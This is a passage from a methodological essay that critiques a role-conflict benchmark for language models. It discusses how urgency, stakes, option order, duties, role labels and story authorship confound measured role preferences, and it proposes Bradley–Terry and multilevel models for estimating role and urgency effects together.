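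Urgency is how soon someone has to act, and stakes are how much is lost if they don't. The benchmark combines the two. Its definition of level 3 mentions serious consequences, and Shin and colleagues told the annotators to judge the "severity" of each situation, which they describe as an assessment of immediate stakes. Three of the situations in this table come from the benchmark, and the one about the will is invented.

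| | Little is lost | Much is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot wait | A candidate forum is streaming now (level 2) | A friend's car has broken down on the highway late at night (level 3) |
| Can wait | A file for a simple hearing in two weeks needs a first look (level 1) | An elderly parent wants help with a will this month (level 2 by definition) |

The forum and the will would both have level 2, even though the forum is happening now and matters little, while the will matters a great deal and can wait a week. A higher level can also mean higher stakes with no clear deadline. In the example that guided GPT-4.1 in writing the situations, the demand on a grandfather rises from regularly checking on his grandchildren to answering their request to discuss serious concerns. If the model chooses a role more often at level 3 than at level 1, it could be responding to time pressure, to the possible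 loss, or to both.

Stakes could also explain some of the apparent role preferences. Air traffic controller ranks highest in GPT-4.1's role-priority index, and ambulance driver, nursing assistant and lifeguard are also near the top. In one conflict between air traffic controller and grandfather, GPT-4.1 chose the controller, explaining that the safety of hundreds of people in the airspace depended on the controller's undivided attention. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but the argument is reasonable. A controller who walks out may endanger many people even on a quiet shift. Choosing that role at level 1 might therefore reflect an inference about consequences rather than a preference for controllers.

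Inferring urgency from a job can also go wrong. Shin and colleagues included ordinary parts of each job, such as training and social interactions, to avoid filling the benchmark with stereotypical emergencies. If the air traffic controller only has to sign up for a refresher course, no aircraft depends on it. A model that still gives the controller priority because the job sounds dangerous is ignoring the situation. The published win rates combine such choices with those where the job does indicate urgency.

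Stating the stakes explicitly would separate a fixed role preference from a response to urgency. For example, a story could say that a controller's shift starts in ten minutes and that a grandchild is upset and wants to talk now. The experimenter would keep those facts fixed and change only the sentence that states the stakes.

| Sentence added to the story | If the model infers the stakes | If it simply favours the role |
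|---|---|---|
| It has been raining since the morning. | Controller usually wins | Controller usually wins |
| A rested, qualified colleague has offered to take the whole shift. | Controller wins much less often | Little change |
| Nobody else can take the shift, and planes are already on their way. | About the same as with the rain | Little change |

The second sentence matters most because it removes the danger without changing the job title or starting time. The third shows how much danger the model had already assumed. If the controller wins far more often once the story mentions the planes, the model had assumed lower stakes before. Real models may well fall between the two columns, with the controller's win rate dropping when the colleague offers to help but staying above one half.

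To test whether the remainder is a role preference, the experimenter could give a low-ranked job the same stated time pressure and possible harm as the controller's. A hairdresser might have bleach on a client's scalp that will cause burns unless someone rinses it off soon, and the controller's story would need an equally limited danger, such as one person with a minor injury. If the model still chose the controller over the grandfather more often than it chose the hairdresser over him, the job title would be the likely reason.

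The colleague's offer also makes the person replaceable as a controller, while the grandchild may not have another grandfather. A model that gives family roles priority might be responding to this difference, so a full test would vary whether someone else can fill each role. For example, the story could mention that the child's grandmother is already on her way.

### When a role may come first

Even if an experimenter fixed all these problems, so that the stories kept their intended urgency and the stakes were clear, a person could still have good reasons for choosing the less urgent demand.

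Many duties consist of small acts that are never urgent. A weekly phone call to one's parents can almost always wait until tomorrow, so someone who always chose the more urgent demand might hardly call at all in a busy year. Under filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents that is central to Confucian ethics, such acts are important regardless of how pressing they are today. The ethics of care, which starts from our responsibilities to particular people who depend on us, can support the same conclusion about a child or a sick friend.

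Professional duties can work in a similar way. A lifeguard has to watch the pool even when every swimmer is fine, because trouble can start at any moment. If a friend calls with an urgent problem, the lifeguard still can't leave until someone takes over. Leaving would be wrong even if no swimmer got into difficulty.

Shin and colleagues discuss filial piety, the ethics of care and Western norms when describing the benchmark's limits. They present the urgency-following policy as a reference point for measuring how models respond to context, not as a universal moral ideal. This fairly answers the objection that they impose one morality on everyone, but it also weakens their criticism of the models. If the best choice sometimes goes against urgency, distance from the urgency-following policy isn't necessarily a fault. In the first version of the paper, they called the models' sensitivity "insufficient"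 and described the scores as evidence of a fundamental limitation in understanding social context. Those conclusions require a standard that the models ought to meet.

The word "objective" causes some of the confusion. The annotators' agreement makes the labels more objective, but not the choice, because two people can agree that one demand is more urgent and still disagree about whether urgency should settle the matter.

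Shin and colleagues didn't tell the models that urgency was the standard either. They told them to base their reasons on a list of ten human values, which included benevolence, security and tradition but not urgency. A second condition could instruct the model to choose whichever demand is more urgent. Suppose a model then picked the role with the higher urgency label 80% of the time, compared with 60% under the original question. The extra 20 points would show that it can recognise urgency in cases where it normally gives more weight to something else.

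Even someone with a strong sense of filial duty would normally postpone the weekly call if a friend were stranded on the highway at night. A duty of this kind outweighs small differences in urgency but not large ones. A model acting on it should often choose the favoured role when the other demand is one level more urgent, but not when the favoured role's demand is routine and the other is critical. Choosing the same role in both cases would need a stronger justification, such as a duty that allows no exceptions or stakes that always favour one side.

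The moral dispute matters less for whether situations affect a model's choices at all, because an experimenter can measure a context effect without deciding which choice is right. Urgency is a good variable for such an experiment, but it is less suitable as a standard for judging which choices are correct, which is how the sensitivity score uses it.

### How people choose

One way to judge the models without settling the moral question is to compare them with people. In *Role Conflict and Personality*, Stouffer and Toby (1951) tried to separate something like a role preference from the demands of the situation. They gave students a questionnaire about hypothetical situations in which personal obligations, such as those of friendship, could conflict with impersonal ones. They inferred a social norm from the obligations students reported in a specific situation. If a student consistently favoured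 one type of obligation across situations, they interpreted this as a predisposition of personality.

They found that people could be ordered on a scale by how much priority each gave to personal or impersonal obligations. This suggests that a consistent preference is an ordinary feature of human answers, so finding one in a language model is weak evidence that the model can't understand social situations. But the scale doesn't show how much each student's answers would change if the less favoured obligation became an emergency, which is the comparison needed here.

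Other researchers soon objected that the invented situations in the questionnaires were too simple to resemble real conflicts, and Stouffer acknowledged the need for studies in settings closer to actual life. In an earlier paper, submitted in 1949, Stouffer noted that a person in a role conflict can try to compromise by meeting some of the expectations on each side, hoping that any punishment will be mild. A forced choice rules this out, and a model giving advice has no employer or spouse who will be angry about its answer. A fair comparison with humans would require asking people the same artificial question that the models receive.

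The annotators' answers can't serve as that comparison, because they were told to set their own priorities aside. Shin and colleagues give no human reference point for the sensitivity score, only theoretical policies, including one that always picks the less urgent demand and would score 225.

The delivery worker example shows that people can agree on which role is more urgent and still choose the other. Most people would probably agree that a forum streaming now is more urgent than a parcel that can arrive at any time today. Many of them might still finish the delivery, because it is their job and they can watch a recording of the forum later.

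Collecting only one answer from each person could hide individual role preferences. Suppose half the participants always put family first and the other half always put work first. Their combined answers would divide evenly at every level of urgency, so the group would appear to have no role preference even though every person in it had an extremely strong one. To avoid this, each participant has to answer several versions of the same conflict.

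This would be practical on a modest scale. Ten pairs of roles with nine stories each make 90 stories. At 150 words per story, that is about 13,500 words, or roughly an hour of reading. If the experimenter used only the two stories per pair that set a critical demand against a routine one, the same reading time would cover 45 pairs. Mixing the pairs together would make the pattern harder to notice. From the answers, the experimenter could measure how much urgency affected each person's choices and how consistently that person favoured certain roles.

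Recruiting participants in several countries would also show whether people choose the less urgent option more often where filial duty is stronger. GPT-4.1 could take the same test. If urgency affected its choices about as much as it affects people's, it would be hard to argue that the model is less sensitive to the situation than people are. An effect well below the human range would support that criticism much better than how far the model falls short of always choosing the more urgent option, which few people may do themselves.

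## What else can make the same role keep winning?

"Father" can beat "judge" in most of the stories that pair them, whatever the urgency levels, even if the model has no preference for fathers. The father may have been option A every time, had the more important duty, or benefited from the way GPT-4.1 wrote the stories. Each of these is a possible *confound*, something that varies together with the role and could produce the same result. An experimenter can test for a confound by changing it while keeping the role the same, or by changing only the role.

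### The order of the options

Shin and colleagues' prompt lists the first role of a pair as option A and the second as option B, and they report no run with the options swapped. The order also seems to stay the same within a pair, since the father comes first in all three father–judge stories they print from the benchmark. If so, a model that always answered A, whatever the story, would pick the same role all nine times and score 125, the same as a role-following policy.

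The order may also depend on the social domain. The family role comes first in all ten printed benchmark stories that include one. This suggests a pattern but doesn't prove it, because the ten stories cover only six pairs, and a random order for each pair would produce the same result about once in 64 tries. Counting the orders in the public dataset would settle the question.

If family roles are always option A, any lean towards A will look like a preference for family. For example, suppose a model has no role preferences but answers A 60% of the time. If the other four domains share the two positions evenly among themselves, family roles will have a fitted strength of 1.5 against 1 for each of the others, which gives family 27% of the total preference across the five domains instead of 20%. Position bias can't explain why GPT-4.1 puts occupations far ahead of family, unless that model leans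 towards B, but it could explain some of the differences between models.

Position has the most influence when a choice is close, as the gambles in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* showed. The reason lies in how a language model picks an answer. It gives each possible answer an internal score, called a logit, and the gap between two scores determines the odds. At temperature τ, the probability of choosing the father over the judge is

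P(father) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/τ))

The table assumes that the first position adds 0.5 to a role's score. It shows how often the father would win if the story alone gave him a small or a large lead.

| Father's lead from the story | Temperature | Father listed first | Judge listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 67% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 92% | 82% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

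Shin and colleagues used temperature 0, at which the model always gives the answer with the higher score, so even a slight bias towards option A makes it choose A in every close story. A role preference should be easiest to see in stories with equal urgency, but these are also likely to include many of the close choices that option position can decide.

Identical options can be used to measure the effect of position, because they differ in nothing else. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) cites such a test of Laya, a model that reads a question with all its options at once and scores each option instead of writing an answer. According to a comment in Laya's code, the scores of five identical options "spread by 3.59". If this is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the odds favored the best position over the worst by about 36 to 1. Laya rescales its scores for questions with three to five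 options, which would reduce those odds to about 8 to 1.

Khan and L also gave Laya 951 ordinary questions with the options in several orders, and its answer changed for 25.8% of the questions. The rate was 54% for the third of questions on which Laya was least confident and 8% for the third on which it was most confident. Further training with shuffled options reduced the overall rate to 7.2%. With the same training questions but a layout that gives all the options the same position, the rate fell to 0.5%, so most of the remaining changes came from the layout. Chatbots work differently from Laya, so these percentages may not apply to them.

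Swapping the options in every real story is a better test than asking a chatbot to choose between "(A) father" and "(B) father", a question so odd that the result might not carry over to real stories. For RoleConflictBench, the swap would take 13,914 more questions per model. The analyst can then average the results from the two orders and report how often the answer changed. Some questions should also list B before A, because a model might favour the letter A rather than the first position.

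The order of events within a story could also make the same role keep winning. In the three printed stories about a son and his friend, the narrator is with his parents or about to call them when the friend calls or messages. A model might tend to choose whichever demand interrupts, or whichever the story mentions last. Testing this would require another version in which the parents call or message while the narrator is with his friend.

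### Four versions of the same conflict

Swapping the order also does not separate a preference for a particular word from the effect of the facts. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, separated these influences in a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b. The model read two short documents, one recent and one out of date, that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" (two ways of running a project). The model might choose "Waterfall" because it has a preference for the word, because the recent document recommends it, or because of where that recommendation appears.

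Fitch ran each pair of words in four versions and measured e, the log odds of choosing "Waterfall" over "Agile". The values of e in this table are invented.

| Version | First document | Second document | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of date: Agile | Recent: Waterfall | 1.1 |
| 2 | Recent: Waterfall | Out of date: Agile | 1.9 |
| 3 | Out of date: Waterfall | Recent: Agile | −0.1 |
| 4 | Recent: Agile | Out of date: Waterfall | −0.9 |

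Three sums separate the three influences:

liking for the word = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4

effect of the source = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

effect of position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

"Waterfall" comes from the recent document in versions 1 and 2 and from the old one in versions 3 and 4. Subtracting one pair of versions from the other leaves the effect of the source. A liking for the word affects both pairs equally, so it cancels out. Position also cancels out, because "Waterfall" appears once in each position within each pair. The same reasoning works for the other two sums. In the example, the liking for the word is 0.5, the source effect is 1.0 and the position effect is −0.4, where the minus sign means the model favours the first document.

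As a check, a fourth sum, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 4, measures whether putting the old document first increases the model's preference for the word "Waterfall", which there is no reason to expect. In the example it is 0. Fitch dropped a pair of words if the absolute value of this sum exceeded 0.5 in any condition.

Gemma favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but the size of the effect varied widely. Moving a recommendation from second to first place multiplied the odds that Gemma chose it by about 1.4 in one condition and 5.9 in another, although the disagreement between the documents was the same. When the documents also stated what kind of source they were, the source had about four times as much influence as position. The experiment used only 13 pairs of words and one small model, so the sizes may differ for other words or models. The variation is still a good reason not to measure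 position bias with one prompt and subtract it from results obtained with another.

For roles, the equivalent is to give each role the same demand in turn and then swap the options. In the next example, one person's car has broken down on the highway and another person needs help assembling furniture. One is the narrator's sibling and the other is a friend. The demands are similar to ones in RoleConflictBench, and the percentages are invented.

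| Version | Option A | Option B | Sibling role chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sibling, broken-down car | Friend, furniture | 90% |
| 2 | Friend, furniture | Sibling, broken-down car | 80% |
| 3 | Sibling, furniture | Friend, broken-down car | 50% |
| 4 | Friend, broken-down car | Sibling, furniture | 40% |

The sibling role wins 65% of the time on average, and the role preference is the 15-percentage-point difference between that and an even split. Giving the sibling the broken-down car instead of the furniture raises the win rate by 40 points on average, and listing the sibling first raises it by 10.

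An experiment with fewer versions would have given a different answer. Version 1 alone suggests a 90% preference for siblings. Swapping only the order of the options would give an average of 85% across versions 1 and 2, mostly because of the broken-down car. Swapping only the demands, with the sibling always listed first, would give 70%, because the sibling also benefited from being option A.

The stories have to be minimal pairs, identical except for the words being exchanged. If GPT-4.1 wrote four new stories instead, they would differ in other ways too. At temperature 0, the model gives only one answer to each version, so the percentages would have to come from many pairs of demands or from the model's probabilities, which Fitch read directly.

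### Duties that only one role has

A role may keep winning because of the duties it was given. Shin and colleagues gave each role three duties, and most roles share none of theirs with any other role. Some situations fit more than one role, since either a friend or a sibling can break down on the highway, but a father can't sign a bail order in a judge's place. A high win rate for "judge" therefore applies only to judges with those three duties. In one story, the father's duty to ensure the family's financial stability became buying a promised Nintendo. If his duties had included nursing a sick child instead, the father might have won more often.

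An analyst can use the dataset to partly check whether the duty affects how often a role wins, by calculating each role's win rate separately for its three duties, at the same urgency levels and against the same opponents where possible. If the father usually wins when he has to discipline his child but usually loses when he has to buy a present, the duty has a large influence. Similar win rates across the three duties would be better evidence for a role preference, although all three could still be unusually weighty.

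Shin and colleagues write that they drew one duty at random for each role in a pair and then combined the two at every urgency level. Their printed examples don't fit this description. In the three father–judge stories, the father has to attend a school event in one, discipline his son in another, and buy a Nintendo in the third. The judge's duty also changes each time.

If duties are drawn once for each pair, the duty the father happens to get affects all nine stories, and the sensitivity score counts that effect as a role preference. If duties are drawn separately for each story, these effects average out much faster, but a change in urgency then often comes with a change of duty. A decision that flips when the father's demand goes from level 1 to level 3 might have flipped because disciplining a son seems more important than buying him a game. The experimenter could avoid both problems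 by using all nine combinations of duties at each combination of urgency levels, but this would require nine times as many stories.

### What the role label covers

The wording of a label can also matter. The benchmark's religious roles include "pastor", "rabbi" and "imam", which are offices, and "jewish", "hindu" and "buddhist", which describe a person's religion more than a role. A model asked to choose between "(A) lawyer" and "(B) hindu" might choose the lawyer just because it makes better sense as a role.

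This affects a claim in the first version of the paper, that GPT-4.1's preferences among religions were 29.8% for Judaism, 29.1% for Christianity, 28.0% for Islam, 9.7% for Hinduism and 3.4% for Buddhism. The first three groups all include clergy or members of religious orders, while Hinduism and Buddhism each have a single role, the ordinary believer. A rabbi or an imam usually has a congregation that depends on him. GPT-4.1 might favour people with such responsibilities, whatever their religion. A fairer comparison would use only the five labels for ordinary believers, or add a Hindu priest and a Buddhist monk. It would also have to give all the believers similar duties, since the list for "Muslim" includes the Hajj, a once-in-a-lifetime journey for many people.

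To test the label alone, the experimenter can keep the story and change the options from roles to actions, such as "attend the open class" and "review the court decision". If the model chooses the father's action much less often than it chose "father", the label contributed to that role's wins. If it chooses the action just as often, the cause must be in the story, which still makes it clear that the narrator is a father.

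### Who meets whom

Shin and colleagues only pair roles from different domains, so an air traffic controller is never paired with an ambulance driver. This inflates the win rates of roles in strong domains. If all 24 occupations had a Bradley–Terry strength of 4 and the other 41 roles had a strength of 1, an occupation would win 80% of its stories in the benchmark, but only 69% if it were also paired with the other occupations.

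The fitted strengths correct for this only if a single scale describes the model's preferences, which may not be the case. For instance, a model might put fathers above most occupations but below religious offices, and the father's strength would then depend on how many religious roles the benchmark includes. To check, the analyst can refit the strengths without one opposing domain and see whether the order of the remaining roles changes.

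### Fathers and mothers

The benchmark's comparison of male and female family roles is its closest approach to a controlled test of the label. The two roles in each pair, such as father and mother or husband and wife, have the same list of duties and situations. In the first version, GPT-4.1's preference among family roles was 36.2% for neutral labels such as "parent", 34.5% for male ones and 29.3% for female ones. Shin and colleagues argue that the gap must come from the model's own preferences, because the identical lists rule out both random noise and differences in stakes.

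Differences in opponents have only a small effect on how often the father and mother win. The benchmark leaves out pairs that mix genders, so the father is never paired with "girlfriend" or "nun", and the mother is never paired with "boyfriend" or "priest". Leaving out only such pairs gives the published total of 1,546. The father and mother therefore each have 45 opponents, 43 of them shared. Even if the father won every story against his two unshared opponents and the mother lost every story against hers, this would change the gap between their overall win rates by only 4.4 percentage points, and the Bradley–Terry model would correct for some of that. Refitting the strengths with only the shared opponents would remove this source of doubt.

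Duties are harder to rule out, because roles can draw different duties from the same lists. The father might be compared with the judge while disciplining his son, and the mother while buying a Nintendo. How much this matters depends on the gap in strength between the roles. Strengths of 34.5 and 29.3 correspond to win rates of about 52% and 48% against an opponent halfway between them, a difference of 4 percentage points.

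We can roughly estimate the effect of randomly drawing duties by assuming that one duty raises a role's chance of winning by 20 points, another lowers it by 20, and the third has no effect, for family roles and opponents alike. If duties are drawn once for each pair, the gap between the average win rates of the five male and five female roles will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a 4-point gap would be unremarkable. If they are drawn separately for each of the nine stories, as the printed examples suggest, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 points, and the draw of duties could hardly explain the gap.

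The stories also differ, so the word "mother" may have changed the story before the tested model saw it. In two of the three father–judge stories, the father's wife phones or texts him about the child, so another parent is available. In a printed story about a mother and her friend, the mother is alone in a supermarket with her son. If GPT-4.1 generally gives fathers more help at home, putting the father's job first should be easier, which would partly hide a preference for men. GPT-4.1's other writing habits could have the opposite effect.

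Across family and other roles, Shin and colleagues found that most of their models preferred male roles. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, for example, favoured them 57.7% to 42.3%. Because all the models read the same stories, their agreement is weaker evidence of a fixed preference than it seems. If the stories happened to give fathers better duties than mothers, that difference could have led every model to favour fathers. The pattern also varies between pairs. GPT-4.1 ranked both father and mother very high, but ranked wife and sister below husband and brother.

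The gender label could well have caused the remaining gap, but the design doesn't trace the gap to the label alone. A direct test would take each story that sets a father against a shared opponent and change "father" to "mother", the pronouns and the partner's gender, while keeping the duty, opponent, urgency and option order the same. Doing this for all five male roles would give 1,935 matched pairs of stories. The reverse edit, from mother to father, is also necessary because a story written for a man may contain details that suit a man.

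Matching makes the test much more sensitive because it leaves out stories that got the same answer in both versions. If the family role won only in the male version 100 times and only in the female version 40 times, the overall gap would be just 3 points. But among the 140 stories where gender changed the answer, chance would almost never produce such an uneven split.

### The model that wrote the stories

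Shin and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage on its own stories. They gave four models both GPT-4.1's stories and the second set, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the sensitivity scores.

| Tested model | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
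| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |

The paper concludes that models have no advantage on their own stories. This seems right for GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by almost 6 points on the stories it wrote, while the other three models barely changed. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the score of a model choosing by coin flip would vary between two sets with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the second set had made urgency clearer, the other models should have improved too. Perhaps Gemini signals urgency in ways that it recognises more easily than other models do, but one case is not enough to establish a general advantage.

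The check also doesn't show whether the same roles win in both sets. A model could have the same sensitivity score on each set while favouring doctors in one and teachers in the other. The analyst would need to fit the role-priority index to each set separately and compare the rankings. If "air traffic controller" came first in both, it would be hard to attribute its lead to GPT-4.1's writing style. The two models may share some writing habits, so people could write a third set from the same situations.

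### Stories written from the role names alone

In the first version, Shin and colleagues also compared three kinds of stories. The first kind only named the two roles, the second added a duty for each, and the third, used in the full benchmark, also added the urgency levels. They calculated how much each pair's win rate changed between kinds, ignoring whether it rose or fell.

| Tested model | Adding duties | Then adding urgency | Role names to full benchmark |
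|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 points | 16.3 points | 23.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.6 points | 15.2 points | 20.9 points |

Chance could explain some of these differences, which Shin and colleagues treat as evidence that the added information changes the decisions. Win rates would differ even between two batches of stories written in the same way. If a model flipped a coin for each story, its win rates in two batches of nine would differ by an average of 18.5 points. If it chose one role 80% of the time in both batches, the average difference would still be about 15 points. A firmer preference would produce less random variation, so some of the reported change may well be real, but the averages alone don't show how much.

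The comparison lacks a baseline, which a second batch of role-only stories would provide. If two role-only batches differ by 12 points on average and a role-only batch differs from the full benchmark by 24, the added information matters. There is no sign that it does if the two role-only batches also differ by 24. The full benchmark also needs several stories for each combination of role pair, duties and urgency levels. GPT-4.1 wrote only one for each, so nobody can tell from the benchmark how often a decision would change if only the story's details were different.

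The published version compares the entropy of the choices instead, but this also depends on the number of stories, because three stories can't divide evenly between two roles. The paper prints three role-only stories for each of its example pairs. If each pair had only those three, choices made by coin flip would have an expected entropy of 0.48 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.63 for nine stories. That gap is almost exactly the reported difference of 0.16, so the number of stories alone could explain it. Both sets need equal numbers of stories per pair for their entropies to be comparable.

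The plots also differ between the role-only stories and the benchmark's stories. In two of the three role-only stories about a father who is a judge, he presides over his own son's case, and GPT-4.1 chose "judge" in all three. In the benchmark's stories, he has to choose between separate tasks at home and at work, and GPT-4.1 chose "father" twice. The printed stories about a friend and a son also list the roles in opposite orders in the two sets. To isolate the effect of urgency, the experimenter would have to keep the plot, duties and option order the same and change only the sentences that make each demand more or less pressing.

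## How can the role effect and the situation effect be estimated together?

Matched stories give a clean comparison for one pair of roles. To compare the influence of roles and circumstances across hundreds of pairs, an analyst needs one formula that contains both. The basic Bradley–Terry model has a strength for each role and nothing for the situation, but two extra terms are enough to fix that:

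log odds of choosing i over j = (θ_i − θ_j) + β(u_i − u_j) + γo

Here θ_i is the logarithm of role i's strength, so θ_i − θ_j is role i's advantage over role j when their demands are equally urgent and position has no effect. The urgency levels of the two demands are u_i and u_j, each from 1 to 3. The symbol o is +1 when role i is option A and −1 when it is option B, and γ is the strength of the pull towards option A. The experimenter sets u and o. The analyst estimates the θs, β and γ together by finding the values that make all the observed choices most probable.

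Each extra urgency level on role i's side multiplies the odds of choosing i by e^β, which is about 2.7 if β is 1. Leaving urgency out, as Shin and colleagues do in their role-priority index, shrinks the estimated leads. If β is 1 and a pair appears at all nine combinations of levels, a true lead of 1.5 will be estimated as about 1.2.

At temperature 0, the probabilities in the formula describe how outcomes vary between stories. A win rate of 80% means the role would win in about 80% of stories with the same pair and urgency levels.

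### How many urgency levels a preference is worth

Suppose β is 1 and the experimenter has balanced the order of the options. The table shows how often role i wins for three sizes of lead.

| Lead of role i | Equal urgency | Rival one level more urgent | Rival two levels more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 88% |

A role with a lead of 1.5 still wins most of the time when its rival's demand is one level more urgent, but not when the demand is two levels more urgent. The two roles are equally likely to win when the urgency gap equals the lead divided by β, which is 1.5 levels here. Offsetting a lead of 4 would take a gap of four levels, which is more than the benchmark's scale allows.

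This exchange rate is easier to compare between models than β is. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random and shrinks the leads and β by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. But if β could plausibly be zero, the ratio could be almost anything, and the analyst should report that the data do not determine it.

The last row of the table shows a *ceiling effect*. When the rival becomes two levels more urgent, the win rate falls by about 44 percentage points for the role with a lead of 1.5, but by only about 10 for the role with a lead of 4. Urgency has exactly the same effect in the formula for both rows, so the smaller drop doesn't show that urgency influences the model less when the favoured role is an air traffic controller.

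Both descriptions are correct. The 10 points matter to a person asking for advice, because that is how often the circumstances would change the answer, while the log odds are more useful to a researcher studying how the model combines roles and facts.

Log odds have an unusually firm basis in language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that the rule a model uses to turn its logits into an answer is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, with the logits as utilities. The log odds of A over B are therefore a real quantity inside the model, but they may not be the sum of one part for the roles and another for urgency.

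In the same experiments, the models' ranking of financial gambles was fairly stable, but adding a clearly worse third gamble could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. An exchange rate depends on how strongly a model prefers one option to another, so it may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

### Does preference outweigh urgency?

Shin and colleagues put their analysis of GPT-4.1 under the heading "Role Preference Overrides Urgency". This claim is testable because the formula expresses both influences in the same units, but the result depends on which roles and levels of urgency the experimenter includes.

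Suppose again that β is 1, and that the θs of all social roles follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a benchmark of 65 roles, the highest θ would exceed the lowest by about 4.7 on average. The largest difference in urgency adds only 2, so preference seems to have more than twice the effect of urgency. With ten roles from the same population, the average gap between the highest and lowest θ would be about 3.1.

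Typical differences are quite unlike these extremes. Two roles picked at random would differ by about 1.1, and urgency would contribute about 0.9 in the average story of a three-by-three design, so the two influences would be nearly equal. With the same language model, the average contribution of urgency would fall to 0.5 if the experimenter dropped level 3, and rise to 1.25 if the experimenter added a fourth level for demands where someone's life is at risk.

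Counting the pairs in which a role preference outweighs a given difference in urgency gives a more stable comparison. In this example, the preference outweighs a one-level difference in 48% of pairs and a two-level difference in 16%. Readers can check a claim such as "in 16% of these pairs, a critical demand would usually lose to a routine one" and see which roles and levels it covers.

The formula also assumes that going from level 1 to level 2 matters as much as going from level 2 to level 3. A model may well treat routine and deferrable demands alike and respond only to critical ones. An analyst can check this by replacing β with a separate effect for each step, which adds only one parameter.

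### Why a 70% share is not a 70% win rate

Shin and colleagues calculate the domain preference score by averaging the strengths of the roles in each of the five domains, then dividing each average by the sum of all five. GPT-4.1's score for occupations is 70.3%, which is easy to misread as the share of stories in which the job wins. A few very strong roles can dominate a domain's average because it is taken over the strengths π, not their logarithms θ.

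The next table gives two invented sets of strengths. In both, every role outside the occupations has a strength of 1.

| | All occupations about equally strong | Two very strong occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the 24 occupations | 9.5 each | 100 for two, 1.25 for the other 22 |
| Occupation's share of preference | 70% | 70% |
| Average win rate against other domains | 90% | 59% |
| Share if the analyst averages θ instead | 70% | 31% |

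In the right-hand column, 22 of the 24 occupations win only 56% of the time, but the domain's share is still 70%, the same as if every job were a strong favourite. GPT-4.1's results may follow a similar pattern, since air traffic controllers and ambulance drivers top its ranking, but the share can't show how strong it is. Averaging θ would limit the influence of the top roles. Reporting how often an occupation beats a role from another domain at equal urgency would be simpler still for most readers.

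### When urgency matters more in some pairs

A single β assumes that urgency has the same effect on the log odds in every pair. To relax this, the analyst can give each pair its own adjustments:

log odds = (θ_i − θ_j + d_ij) + (β + b_ij)(u_i − u_j) + γo

The term d_ij allows a pair to depart from the overall ranking. For example, a model might rank judges above friends and friends above fathers, yet prefer fathers to judges. The term b_ij allows urgency to have a larger or smaller effect in that pair.

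Nine answers are far too few to estimate two such numbers for each pair separately. The usual solution is a multilevel model, which treats the b_ij as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation from all the pairs together. The model moves each pair's estimate towards the average, and further when the pair's data are weak. The standard deviation is often more useful than the individual values, because it measures the variation that distinguishes Model E from Model D.

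Pairs in which one role wins all nine stories remain ambiguous, because urgency may have no effect or the role's lead may be too large for urgency to overcome. With a lead of 4 and a β of 1, the stronger role would win all nine stories in about 74% of pairs, even though urgency affects the log odds as much as in any other pair. More sophisticated statistics can't separate the two explanations using the same answers, so the experimenter has to make the two options more evenly matched or use a stronger cue.

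Experiments on AI shopping agents illustrate the first remedy. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) added short sales messages to one of the products an agent could buy. When the products had the same price and rating, the messages shifted the choices of 14 of the 17 models by 10 to 60 percentage points on average. Many effects were also strong without this matching, but every message had a significant average effect once price and rating gave the agent no reason to prefer either product. An experimenter who wants to detect a weak situational cue should therefore test it on roles that the model prefers almost equally.

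### How certain the estimates are

The benchmark's 13,914 stories are not independent, because each pair of roles appears in nine of them and anything peculiar about a pair affects all nine. Standard errors, which measure the likely random error in an estimate, will be wrong if the analyst treats every answer as independent. *Clustering* the standard errors by pair allows for correlation within a pair, but it may still understate the uncertainty about θ, because each role also appears in many pairs.

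Repeated sampling makes the problem worse. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) adapted a factorial survey, in which people rate short descriptions whose details vary systematically, for use with language models. It collected 200 answers per description and clustered the errors by description. If an experiment has 100 descriptions with 200 answers each, and answers to the same description have a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 answers give about as precise an estimate of the overall average as 200 independent answers would.

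Clustering can narrow the margin of error as well as widen it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which looked for demographic bias in models' decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage, recalculated its main ranking results with errors clustered by the group of cases that a model ranked together. The new intervals ranged from 87% narrower to 114% wider, but no conclusion changed. Some narrowing is plausible for urgency because a model's preference for one role affects all nine stories of a pair and cancels out when the analyst compares urgency levels within that pair.

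Adding terms to a formula always improves its fit to the data used to fit it, so the analyst also needs to check the formula on data not used in the fitting. For example, the analyst can fit it to 80% of the pairs and predict the choices in the rest. The predictions can be scored by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the choice the model made. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.69.

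Three versions of the formula are worth comparing: one with only roles, one with only urgency, and one with both. If including roles improves the predictions for pairs that were left out when fitting the formula, the model has something like a general ranking of roles. If it doesn't, the model could still have strong preferences that follow no ranking, like Model E in the version where each role is the favourite in half of its fixed pairs. To test the pair-specific terms, the analyst has to hold back individual stories rather than whole pairs, because estimating a pair's term requires data from some of that pair's stories.

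### Conjoint analysis

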